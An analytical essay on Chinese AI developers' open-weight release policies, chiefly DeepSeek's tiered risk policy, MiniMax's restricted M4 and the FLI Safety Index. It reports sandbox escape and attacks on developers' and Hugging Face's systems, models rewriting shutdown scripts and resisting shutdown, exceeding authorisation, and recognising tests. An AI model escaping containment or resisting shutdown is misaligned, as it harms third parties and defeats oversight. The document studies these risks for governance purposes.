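On 20 November MiniMax published results from a research model that it said was for internal use only. Its staff had set the model to attack cryptographic schemes, many of them former candidates in competitions run by NIST, the American standards agency. For LOCKER, a scheme nobody had broken in practice, the model cut the data in a central calculation from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes, then recovered the secret in two seconds. It also found that the official code for a signature scheme had one "&" where it needed two, which let the model forge signatures.

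LOCKER never became a standard, so this result did not endanger ordinary banking or messaging. But MiniMax had shown that it had a model with unusual offensive skill and was willing to disclose this without releasing the model.

Two weeks later it launched M4. MiniMax calls it the company's most intelligent model and places it at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models on most tasks. According to Ma, the company found in testing that M4 could:

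- break published modern codes that had no publicly reported breaks
- find and repair many serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software that people already rely on
- combine several flaws to escape from its sandbox (the isolated environment in which testers run a model), gain higher privileges on an outside machine and attack MiniMax's own systems

The attack on its own systems led MiniMax to strengthen its defences. It then restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and said it would offer those capabilities separately to a few approved research institutions in China. In *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков*, a report for a Russian security site, Antipov (2026) also attributes the restrictions to M4's performance in cyber tests. He adds that MiniMax acknowledges a substantial gap between M4 and the most advanced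 foreign models.

Like Anthropic with Mythos, MiniMax gives a selected group abilities that the public does not get. But Anthropic withheld the whole model from the public, while MiniMax released a reduced version to everyone. MiniMax also limited M4's full abilities to domestic institutions, so a foreign company would have to hope that a Chinese institution found and reported any flaw in its software that M4 could detect.

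M4 is available through MiniMax's coding product and API. According to TechNode, the company plans to publish the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks. Before then, it needs restrictions that will still work on a downloaded model. If MiniMax has only been filtering requests on its servers, the published weights would still contain the restricted abilities. Even if it has trained those abilities out, a determined user may be able to train some of them back in.

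Safety may not be the only reason for the delay. Until MiniMax publishes M4's weights, every customer has to pay MiniMax to use the model. After that, other companies can host it and compete on price, so even a developer with no safety concerns would find a few weeks of exclusive service attractive. The restrictions on some capabilities are better evidence of safety concerns, because a company that cared only about revenue would presumably have sold those capabilities to anyone.

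MiniMax has no known safety framework, so it restricted M4 without having published a rule in advance, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Outsiders can't tell which evaluation result would lead MiniMax to withhold M4's weights, or whether it would treat M5 the same way.

### How DeepSeek's policy works

DeepSeek did publish a rule in advance, posting a 12-page summary of its internal policy on its website on 3 December. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that others have described the policy as the first from a Chinese frontier developer to address risk specifically for open weights. DeepSeek says it remains committed to publishing weights and presents the policy as a way to manage the risks while keeping the benefits.

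The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. They closely match those in the European Union's code of practice. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably guide, change or shut down a model. 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that, for DeepSeek, this includes a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people, seeking power or resisting changes to its goals.

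In each area, the evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DeepSeek separates ability from tendency because a model that can deceive but does not tend to presents a different problem from one that deceives unprompted.

The answer to the question about safeguards depends on whether people will use the model through a hosted service or download its weights, so DeepSeek approves each form of release separately. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, evaluators must repeat the tests in all four areas with the service's filters switched off, because the download does not include them.

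DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference groups: the strongest models that anyone can download, and the world's leading, mostly American models that developers offer only through controlled services. The comparison places the model in one of three tiers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that DeepSeek assigns a tier for each risk area rather than using the model's overall ranking. A model with mediocre general scores could therefore face the strictest conditions if it were exceptionally good at biology.

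| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Complete a red-line analysis, apply safeguards, test without filters, consider a staged release and obtain committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show in a red-line analysis that the remaining risk is below the red line by a margin recorded internally, and obtain committee approval |

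A red-line analysis estimates how close the model comes to an unacceptable outcome. ChinaTechNews reports that, for this analysis, DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. DeepSeek has thus made general guidance part of its own release decisions, with a named body to apply it.

For each danger, DeepSeek also records the severity, likelihood, uncertainty and its sources, and the marginal and cumulative contributions, as 程 reported in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). The cumulative contribution presumably covers the combined effect of a series of releases, the problem Bengio and colleagues warned about.

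L2 models should preferably have safeguards that still work after release, such as filtering the training data. DeepSeek also lists its licence and terms of use among its measures for open models. These will do little against criminals, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

DeepSeek's new AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee must approve the publication of any L2 or L3 weights. Its seven or more members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek also requires its evaluation teams to be independent of its release teams. That should make it harder for a product manager to influence a test result,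 but managers and product staff still sit on the committee that decides how to respond to it.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not release the model. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) lists the alternatives as pausing the release, switching to another version of the model, or removing the dangerous ability. Moonshot had already removed a dangerous ability from K3.1 Pro.

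### What the policy leaves to judgement

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. The policy sets no minimum safety margin for an L3 model, so the committee could accept a narrow one. For an L2 model, DeepSeek only has to "consider" a staged release.

Even assigning a model to a tier requires judgement. In hacking, a model may beat the best open competitor at finding flaws but lose to it at exploiting them, and DeepSeek's evaluators then have to decide whether it is L1 or L2. They also have to decide which models belong in the frontier group. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations. If DeepSeek had counted it as part of the frontier, fewer of its models would have reached L3 in hacking.

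DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. The card must confirm that the company evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas it covered, summarise the results (including those of outside evaluators) and give the reasons for the release. If DeepSeek keeps this promise, it will go further than the AIIA Commitments, which do not require companies to publish test results.

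DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin. It may have a good reason, because a detailed account of how close a model comes to helping with a bioweapon could help someone who wants one. But unless DeepSeek shares the analysis with a trusted actor, as the Seoul Commitments require of their signatories, outsiders would know only that DeepSeek had found the margin sufficient. 刘 doubts that companies in general will strictly enforce their own safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests.

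DeepSeek's existing flagship, V4 Pro, would probably have faced few of the new conditions. Concordia AI found it weaker than the best open models in every risk area, which would make it L1 in all of them. DeepSeek's evaluators would consider the model's tendency to rewrite shutdown scripts and could refuse a release because of it, but that tendency would not raise the model's tier, because the tiers measure ability.

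### An example with invented scores

Suppose a single score from 0 to 100 measures hacking ability. The best open model scores 60, and the frontier is at 80. DeepSeek has three candidate models. The one that scores 55 is L1 because it is below the best open model. The one that scores 70 is L2 because it is between the two references, and the one that scores 82 is L3 because it is above the frontier.

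Suppose also that DeepSeek's experts place the red line at 75. They analyse the model that scored 70 and find that it falls below the line, and DeepSeek publishes its weights with the committee's approval. The best open model now scores 70. A few months later, DeepSeek has a new candidate that scores 69. It would have been L2 before that release, but it is now L1, so DeepSeek can release it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

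So far this has done no harm, since 69 is also below the red line. But suppose a rival with no safety policy published a model that scored 78, and DeepSeek's next candidate scored 77. The candidate would be over the red line, but it would also be L1 because it would be weaker than the best open model. The red-line analysis, the step designed to catch this problem, would no longer be compulsory, though the ordinary safety assessment might still catch it.

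Finally, an American company launches a hosted model that scores 90. DeepSeek had held back its own model, which scores 82, as L3. That model is now below the frontier, so it becomes L2.

| Situation | Best open model | Frontier | Candidate | Tier | Under a fixed limit of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 80 | 55 | L1 | Allowed |
| At the start | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 | Allowed |
| At the start | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 | Refused |
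| DeepSeek has published the 70 | 70 | 80 | 69 | L1 | Allowed |
| A rival has published a 78 | 78 | 80 | 77 | L1 | Refused |
| An American company hosts a 90 | 78 | 90 | 82 | L2 | Refused |

The standard for DeepSeek's candidates loosened because competitors released stronger models; none of the candidates became safer when its tier changed. The standard is very unlikely to tighten again, since nobody can recall published weights.

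### Relative and fixed limits

The case for a relative limit is that withholding a model achieves little when people can download a better one. An attacker who wants help with hacking will use the rival's model, which scores 78, whether or not DeepSeek releases its own, which scores 77. If DeepSeek withheld its model, it would lose users and influence, and researchers would lose a model they could study. A developer that trails its competitors can also apply a relative limit more easily than a fixed one, because it only has to run the same tests on two models and compare the scores. To set a fixed limit, it would have to determine what score corresponds to a serious danger, which nobody knows how to do precisely.

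This reasoning works better for the open reference than for the frontier. When a rival publishes weights, attackers gain a model without filters, but when an American company launches a stronger hosted model, they gain only what they can get out of it despite its safeguards. The hosted model's score of 90 therefore doesn't make DeepSeek's model, which scores 82, any less dangerous as a download. It still moves DeepSeek's model from L3 to L2, where the policy no longer requires a recorded safety margin. The loosening is limited, because an L2 model still needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval.

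A model that scores slightly lower than the open reference model may still be harmful. It might run on cheaper computers or be easier to retrain, and models with similar total scores can have different strengths. Defenders who had prepared for attacks made with one model would then have to prepare for attacks made with another.

The relative limit also gives the most influence to the least careful developer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by the non-profit SaferAI. The model was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set. DeepSeek compares only abilities, so a model that refuses nothing can raise the open reference as much as one with strong safeguards.

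A fixed limit avoids this, because no competitor can move it. The developer can also say before training a model what result would stop its release, and outsiders can hold it to that. But a careful developer is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't keep to the same limit. If DeepSeek refuses to publish anything above 75 while its rivals publish models at 78 and then 85, it will have few users left and will have prevented little harm. Its managers would then be under strong pressure to raise the limit, so a fixed limit may also loosen over time. They would have to change the text publicly, though, whereas under the relative standard the permitted level rises without anyone making a decision.

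DeepSeek's policy combines a red line that is meant to be fixed with a relative tier that determines whether DeepSeek has to check a model against that line. This would work well if every developer of open models checked its strongest releases against the same red line, because the best open model would never be over the line and anything weaker would be safe to publish as L1. But if one developer ignored the line and released a model over it, the others could release models over it too without breaking their own rules. DeepSeek could mostly fix this by requiring a red-line analysis for any L1 model whose reference competitor had crossed the line.

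This problem could soon arise in practice. MiniMax claims that M4 is at the frontier of open-source models and hopes to publish its weights within weeks. If M4 is the strongest open model at hacking, DeepSeek can treat any weaker model as L1 in that area, even if MiniMax's evaluations were poor.

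## Do developers copy each other, or learn from the same evidence?

DeepSeek's policy is a good place to look for copying because its writers could have chosen different categories, terms or arguments at many points. Where an arbitrary choice matches one in an earlier document, they had probably read that document or something derived from it.

### Tracing the red lines

The red lines have the clearest origin. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to the categories in version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Version 1.0 used the red and yellow lines from *Towards AI-45° Law*. That paper cites Anthropic's responsible scaling policies and proposes a similar trigger, under which a model below the yellow line needs only basic testing and a model above it needs stricter safety measures. Anthropic's idea of September 2023 reached DeepSeek a little over three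 years later, through three Chinese documents.

DeepSeek adopted only part of Anthropic's approach. Anthropic requires stricter safeguards once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. DeepSeek treats the same outcomes as unacceptable, but it decides how closely to examine a model by comparing it with competitors' models. The citations alone don't show this change.

The open-weight companion to version 2.0 shows more fully what Chinese framework writers read. About 15 of the 81 works that Tse and colleagues list come from Chinese organisations, and most of the others are Western. They cite OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss for the practice of fine-tuning a model for harm and measuring the result. They cite *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, for the advice to judge a release by what it adds to existing tools. Much of their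 advice on staged release relies on Britain's AI Security Institute, and they cite Meta's framework as an admission that developers still have few ways to monitor a model once its weights are public.

A citation shows that a writer knew of a text, but people also look for citations after they have made up their minds. These citations come from the companion, too, so they are weak evidence of where the red lines in version 2.0 came from.

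### Five benefits in the same order

DeepSeek's case for open weights provides better evidence of copying. In 程's account of the policy, DeepSeek lists five benefits:

1. faster academic research
2. economic innovation
3. greater transparency
4. data that stays under local governance
5. customisable defences that complement closed systems and reduce dependence on any single point of failure

Tse and colleagues give the same five benefits in the same order. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, but some orders are more natural than others, so the chance of a coincidental match is higher than one in 120. Still, two writers are unlikely to have thought of the fifth item independently. Both documents also treat the main question as which release channel suits a model, rather than whether to release it.

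The companion came out in November 2026 and the policy on 3 December, so DeepSeek may have borrowed from the companion. But Concordia AI was assessing a DeepSeek model that autumn, and either organisation could have seen the other's draft. Both could also have used a third text. In any of these cases, the last step in the transmission probably took place within China.

The list of risk areas is harder to trace. DeepSeek's four areas nearly match those in a sample framework that METR based on a draft of the European code of practice and published in English, French and Chinese. But METR's sample groups radiological and nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones. DeepSeek leaves out the first two, as do the red lines in version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, which suggests that DeepSeek took its list from there. The policy's title, however, contains the term "systemic risk", which European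 law uses for this whole class of dangers. Tse and colleagues use it for something separate from misuse, accidents and loss of control, so DeepSeek's staff seem to have taken the term from a European source.

DeepSeek also departs from the companion on an important point by testing for loss of control, with its filters off, before it publishes any weights. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they found no substantial evidence that it does. But Concordia AI's own assessment had just found that V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts more than three times as often without guardrails, which was a reason to run such a test. This looks like learning from evidence, although a developer copying the European list would have included loss of control too.

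### Where did the reference models come from?

The tiers in DeepSeek's policy depend on how a model compares with the best open model and with the best closed models. OpenAI had made both kinds of comparison in a study before it released gpt-oss. DeepSeek's staff had good reason to know the study, because their R1 was one of the open models in it.

OpenAI used its comparisons for a single decision, however, and did not turn them into tiers. Tse and colleagues do have tiers, but they compare a release only with the closed frontier:

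| Ability compared with the best closed models | Checks that the companion recommends |
|---|---|
| Above | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring |
| Level | Standard evaluations and shared safety guidance |
| Well below | Simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry and the open-source community |

The two schemes can require different checks for the same model. Suppose a model is better at hacking than every open model but still well below the best closed ones. The companion requires only light checks, although releasing the model would give attackers something they could not download before. DeepSeek's policy classes the model as L2, which requires a red-line analysis and the ethics committee's approval. If DeepSeek took its tiers from the companion, it changed them considerably.

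DeepSeek could also have chosen its two reference groups without copying another developer. Developers routinely compare new models with competitors' at launch, and DeepSeek had already compared R1's safety with that of Western models for *Nature*. A company that publishes the weights of a model behind the frontier would obviously ask whether the model gives attackers more than they can already download, and whether it is close to the strongest model anyone has. Answering those questions means comparing the model with the same two groups.

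DeepSeek most likely borrowed part of its approach and devised the rest. Western researchers had set out the reasoning about added risk by 2024, and OpenAI had applied it in public, so DeepSeek probably did not invent that part. The three tiers and their approvals appear to be DeepSeek's own. This would be localisation in Acharya's sense, since DeepSeek kept the core of a foreign idea and built a rule around its own practice of publishing weights.

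### The people in between

Concordia AI is the most important documented intermediary. It co-wrote the Shanghai framework and the open-weight companion, and DeepSeek hired it as an evaluator. It also works with Western researchers. It held a workshop on open-weight risks at a conference in Paris in 2026, and another in Shanghai with the American group FAR.AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists Concordia among its authors' affiliations, alongside Oxford, MIT and SaferAI.

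Ideas can spread through such contacts. For example, Stephen Casper, a Harvard researcher, gave feedback on the companion and is an author of six works in its bibliography, including studies of tampering with released models and of filtering training data. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers simulate tampering and filter their training data. Influence of this kind is close to what DiMaggio and Powell call normative pressure.

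Another of Casper's six papers argues that testers cannot audit a model rigorously if they can only send it questions. Tse and colleagues cite it when they recommend full access to a model's weights and internal states. Concordia AI had adopted this recommendation in writing, but that same month it assessed V4 Pro through an API, even though DeepSeek, its best-known client, had published the weights. Concordia may have used the API because fine-tuning such a large model is expensive.

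In 2026 the European AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The choice suggests that European officials valued Concordia's experience, but it does not show that Concordia brought any rule back to China. The terms of the DeepSeek assessment also address evaluators' independence, but Concordia could have taken them from ordinary auditing.

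Senior scientists form a second network. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists the steering committee for a shared set of research priorities. Its members include Brian Tse of Concordia AI, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Andrew Yao, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading Western developers. Tse and colleagues cite the document on points including the irreversibility of open releases, so at least some of its content has entered Chinese guidance.

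The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together many of the same people. The March 2024 dialogue in Beijing called for red lines on self-replication, weapons and cyberattacks, and is a plausible source for the red lines Zhou proposed that year. Concordia AI reported that Chinese and foreign scientists at the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai signed a statement calling for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design, but this came too late to have influenced Zhou's proposal. The dialogues gave scientists in both countries a common vocabulary, but it is much harder to find a company's release decision that resulted from them.

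The founders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, brought a foreign type of institution to China. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews, trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists who were worried about AI in the late 2010s. Invitations to foreign meetings, including the Bletchley summit, helped make their concern respectable at home. After Britain and the United States had set up institutes, the group created a Chinese one and described it in English as "China's version of an AI Safety Institute". The British and American institutes test models, but CnAISDA took on little domestic testing, although some of its members run their own tests. As of June 2025, it had not led to stricter evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

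Shared tools pass on a method in more detail than a statement can. When Concordia AI tested DeepSeek with Anthropic's Agentic-Misalignment benchmark, it reused the benchmark's specific scenarios and scoring methods. It also inherited a weakness, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro often recognised the scenarios as tests.

Experts have shared ideas across a more dangerous rivalry than this one. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that American strategists and scientists developed the idea of nuclear arms control, persuaded their own government to adopt it, and helped spread it to the Soviet Union by meeting their counterparts. This prepared the way for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The comparison fails for companies because each superpower's government owned all its country's nuclear weapons, so experts had to convince only the leadership. In China, dozens of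 developers make their own release decisions unless the state intervenes, and each can win customers when another holds back.

### Evidence from a rival, and evidence of one's own

MiniMax's response to M4 is the strongest case of a developer learning from evidence. As Ma reported, MiniMax hardened its internal systems after the model attacked them in testing. The company could see the problem without a foreign example, and its remedy addressed what had gone wrong. The account comes from MiniMax, which had an interest in showing how capable M4 was.

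OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a similar accident. During internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, the platform that hosts many open models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Since two companies in rival countries had the same kind of accident, similar precautions at both would not necessarily mean that one had copied the other.

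A developer can also learn from someone else's accident, but a rival's report is less convincing than its own test. For example, a Chinese developer might put the chance that its models would attack real systems at 20%. If an honest American accident report is 80% likely when the danger is real and 20% likely when it isn't, then by Bayes' rule the report raises the developer's estimate to 50%.

Now suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the competitor would publish an alarming report whether or not the danger is real, perhaps to win support for restrictions on Chinese models. The probability of seeing the report is then 90% if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't. Because the first is only 1.5 times the second, the developer's estimate that the danger is real rises to just 27%. If the developer then repeats the test and also finds the danger, with a result as informative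 as an honest report, its estimate rises to 60%.

Some people in China distrust American warnings in this way. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Ma that talk of the dangers of Chinese open models turns security into a tool of rivalry.

Researchers at CAICT, the ministry think tank, responded to foreign reports by running their own tests. In October 2026 Hu Naying, a safety official there, wrote in 新华网's *AI越界警示* (2026) that several AI companies and research institutions had disclosed models that left their assigned tasks and entered real systems. CAICT tried to reproduce this behaviour and found that some frontier models would exceed their authorisation and attack real systems under particular test conditions. Hu added that the incidents did not prove a general loss of control, and that some of the tests lacked the safeguards used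 in public products. Hu would have had little reason to add these caveats if CAICT were only repeating foreign warnings.

Her recommendations draw on both the incidents, which gave her a reason to act, and foreign practice, which offered possible measures. She argues from the incidents that an instruction not to use the internet is no substitute for cutting the network connection. She also mentions safety frameworks, restricted access and staged release at leading companies abroad, and calls for independent testing before highly autonomous models are released. CAICT's conclusions may reach developers through its work on the AIIA Commitments, but Hu's article does not show that they have.

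### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Many developers in different countries saw further evidence at the same time that AI was aiding cyberattacks. In September 2026 TC260, the Chinese standards committee, warned that AI was making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, some of which ran on cheap open models.

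If developers are responding to a common shock, they should adopt different measures on the same subject, and some of the Chinese decisions fit this pattern well. Moonshot removed cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, while MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities. Published research may explain why Moonshot chose this method. By August 2025, several studies, including one from Anthropic, had found that filtering dangerous material out of training data could be effective, and Tse and colleagues judge it one of the most durable defences for open-weight models.

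The attacks do not explain everything, because Z.ai announced the staged release of GLM-5.3 on 14 August, before the rise that the British agency reported. It cited the risk that people would use the model for both defence and attack. Vetted security partners tested the model first, and then other users got access, including through an API. Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai could have copied the first step from Anthropic, which had given selected defenders access to Mythos four months earlier, but Anthropic had no plan to publish weights.

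MiniMax later planned a similar release order for M4, with a hosted service first and weights after evaluations. By then Z.ai had set a Chinese precedent. In the threshold model, a domestic example can persuade developers that would not follow a foreign rival, so Z.ai's example may have influenced MiniMax. The dates are consistent with this, but they would also be consistent with both companies independently deciding that the order was sensible.

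DeepSeek's policy is also too broad to be a response to cyberattacks alone, because it covers biology, manipulation and loss of control as well. News from America doesn't explain the policy's contents either. 程 notes that on Tuesday of the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced plans to slow down. DeepSeek could hardly have written its policy and set up an ethics committee in two days, and it had commissioned Concordia AI's assessment well before the announcements. At most, they might have affected which day DeepSeek published the policy.

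### Official talks and parallel tracks

Governments could also pass safety practices to each other. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. According to the chronology in Concordia AI's newsletter, the talks took place in September, shortly before the two leaders met again. That was too late to influence the Shanghai framework or the release of GLM-5.3. Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek acted after the talks, so officials could in principle have encouraged them. But in December the *Global Times* still described the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, which is far less than agreeing on a test or a release rule.

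Sheehan (2026) argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that the two countries can make progress without such an agreement. In his approach, "AI safety in parallel", each government reduces the risks from its own AI because it considers this essential to its national security, whatever the other does. Talks help each side learn better methods. They also show that both sides understand the danger, which makes each side less likely to assume that its rival has abandoned safety to win a race.

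Sheehan does not think this requires trust. American officials can't just take a Chinese counterpart's word that he takes a risk seriously, but a detailed conversation will often reveal whether he has thought about it. Sheehan accepts that some exchanges would be dangerous, because a method for testing an ability can also help someone build it. He would share techniques that improve safety much more than capability, such as one that improves safety by 25% and capability by 2%. He also wants the United States to walk away if China offers safety measures only in return for looser chip controls, since he doubts that half-hearted concessions would work.

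If Sheehan is right, similar practices in the two countries need not mean that either has accepted the other's norms. They may come from similar interests, aided by some borrowed methods. His essay is mainly a proposal, but MiniMax behaved much as he would predict when it strengthened its own defences and reserved M4's restricted abilities for institutions in China.

Self-interest is a weaker reason to withhold weights. The developer takes the whole loss from holding a model back, while most of the people it protects are strangers, many of them in other countries. A government has more reason to care, because attackers can use a downloaded model against targets in the country that produced it. Parallel action is therefore more likely to limit open-weight releases if governments require restraint than if they leave the decision to each company.

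## Does reputation push developers to adopt?

A better reputation can make up for some of what a developer loses by withholding a model's weights, but only if the developer needs the good opinion of people who notice. For a Chinese developer, those people could be other researchers, investors, users, foreign governments or the Chinese government.

### Who is watching?

*Researchers* provide the clearest case. DeepSeek added detail about R1's safety because *Nature*'s referees asked for it. Moonshot also seems to have had expert readers in mind when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro with hacking scores for both the released model and an unfiltered version. In the newsletter article *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls this section of the announcement frank and unusual for a model launch, but adds that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out. Moonshot had promised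 the weights within eleven days, so inventing the released model's score would have been risky. But the unfiltered version stayed private, so outsiders still couldn't check the claimed improvement, which depends on that version's score.

Foreign governments had criticised Moonshot on the same subject. British and American evaluators tested K3, the previous model, on a simulated attack on a company network. NIST reports that K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. Moonshot then weakened its next model's hacking skills by changing the training data, although the evaluators had found fault with the safeguards. In the remarks that AsiaOne reported, Moonshot did not mention the evaluators when it explained the change.

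*Beijing's* opinion seems to matter to Chinese companies, but its effect is hard to separate from that of its orders. Seventeen companies signed the ministry-backed AIIA Commitments, while only three signed the Seoul Commitments. MiniMax may also have had officials in mind when it reserved M4's restricted abilities for what Ma describes as "compliant domestic research institutions". Neither case shows whether the companies wanted approval or feared a penalty.

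No public document shows an investor asking DeepSeek or Moonshot for a safety measure, although both companies were seeking money in 2026 and so had good reason to avoid a scandal. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). Moonshot had raised $2 billion in May (Fortune, 2026) and was planning to sell shares to the public, according to a story linked from ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). DeepSeek attracted its backers without a published framework, and had 31 known investors on 19 November, two weeks before its policy appeared, according to a headline beside 刘's article on the policy.

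*Users* have shown the least interest. The delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi K2.6 some of its simpler work, and the coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent. Fortune's account of these customers focuses on price, with K3 at $15 per million output tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) and Anthropic's Fable at $50. Another headline beside 刘's article reports that by 23 November DeepSeek had led a weekly ranking of model use for five weeks. During that time Fangcun AI reported that a DeepSeek model would interfere with its own shutdown, and users evidently did not leave in large numbers.

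### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, publishes grades for AI developers about twice a year. It says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (two-page summary of the *AI Safety Index*, 2026). When the first edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that he did not want to shame anybody and hoped executives would treat the grades as universities treat the *U.S. News* rankings. The comparison also suggests a weakness, since a university can climb a ranking by changing only what it reports.

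The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the latest edition, grades nine companies. Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports, outside benchmarks and a 35-question survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, one of them based in China, then graded the companies against absolute standards in the domains they knew best, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domains. A score of 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

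| Developer | November 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | Not graded | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |

The 2024 grades come from an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The July 2025 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*.

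In July 2026 all three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, the domain that covers dangerous-capability evaluations, because they had published almost nothing to assess. They did better on current harms, where outside benchmarks count for more. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- there, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Low grades were not confined to China, since Mistral, a French company, came last with 0.33.

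DeepSeek's rise to a D in December 2025 and its fall back to an F may have had little to do with its conduct. For the winter edition, the institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, which could have made them more generous to companies that follow state rules instead of publishing their own. The institute kept the guide in 2026, so the guide cannot explain the fall. The fall could instead be due to the summer edition's two new indicators, its one new reviewer, or reviewers changing their minds.

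The grades mostly measure disclosure. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that it is often hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the method penalises open models. The objection has some merit, because one indicator concerns protection against fine-tuning that removes safeguards, and a developer can do much less about that once it has published the weights. But Z.ai and Alibaba also publish weights, and both scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

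### Did the low-graded developers change?

In July 2026 the institute advised DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, in identical words, to publish a full safety framework and a governance structure, go beyond "passive deference to regulation", and set up a whistleblower policy. Five months later DeepSeek published a framework and announced an ethics committee. This meets the first recommendation and arguably the second, but DeepSeek is not known to have acted on the third.

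DeepSeek has shown no sign of caring about the Index, which weakens this as evidence of the Index's influence. It did not answer the institute's survey in July 2025 or July 2026. Z.ai answered both times and still has no known framework, although it released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026 and helped write the open-weight guidance in November. Alibaba has no known framework either. Moonshot, MiniMax and Tencent, which the institute has never graded, all took new precautions that autumn. Developers therefore did not need a bad grade to change, and a bad grade was not enough to bring about the change the institute had asked for.

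The record of the Western companies supports the same conclusion. Meta rose from an F to a D+ over four editions and published a more detailed framework, but the institute notes that American and European legal deadlines were approaching. xAI fell to an F and stopped answering the survey. When NBC News asked about its grade in the winter edition, xAI sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", according to American Bazaar, which cited NBC.

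Tegmark told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that their growing participation "shows that they care". He is in a position to hear about such discussions, but he also runs the Index. The share of companies participating rose from three of seven in July 2025 to five of eight that December, then fell to five of nine. Filling in a questionnaire is also a much smaller commitment than delaying a model.

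### Does the timing fit?

On 9 October 2026 Reuters reported SemiAnalysis's count of how rarely Chinese developers publish safety results, and on 27 October it reported critical findings from Fangcun's tests of DeepSeek. Several developers acted within two months.

| Decision | Date | After the SemiAnalysis report | After the Fangcun report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot announces curbs on K3.1 Pro | 24 October | 15 days | 3 days before |
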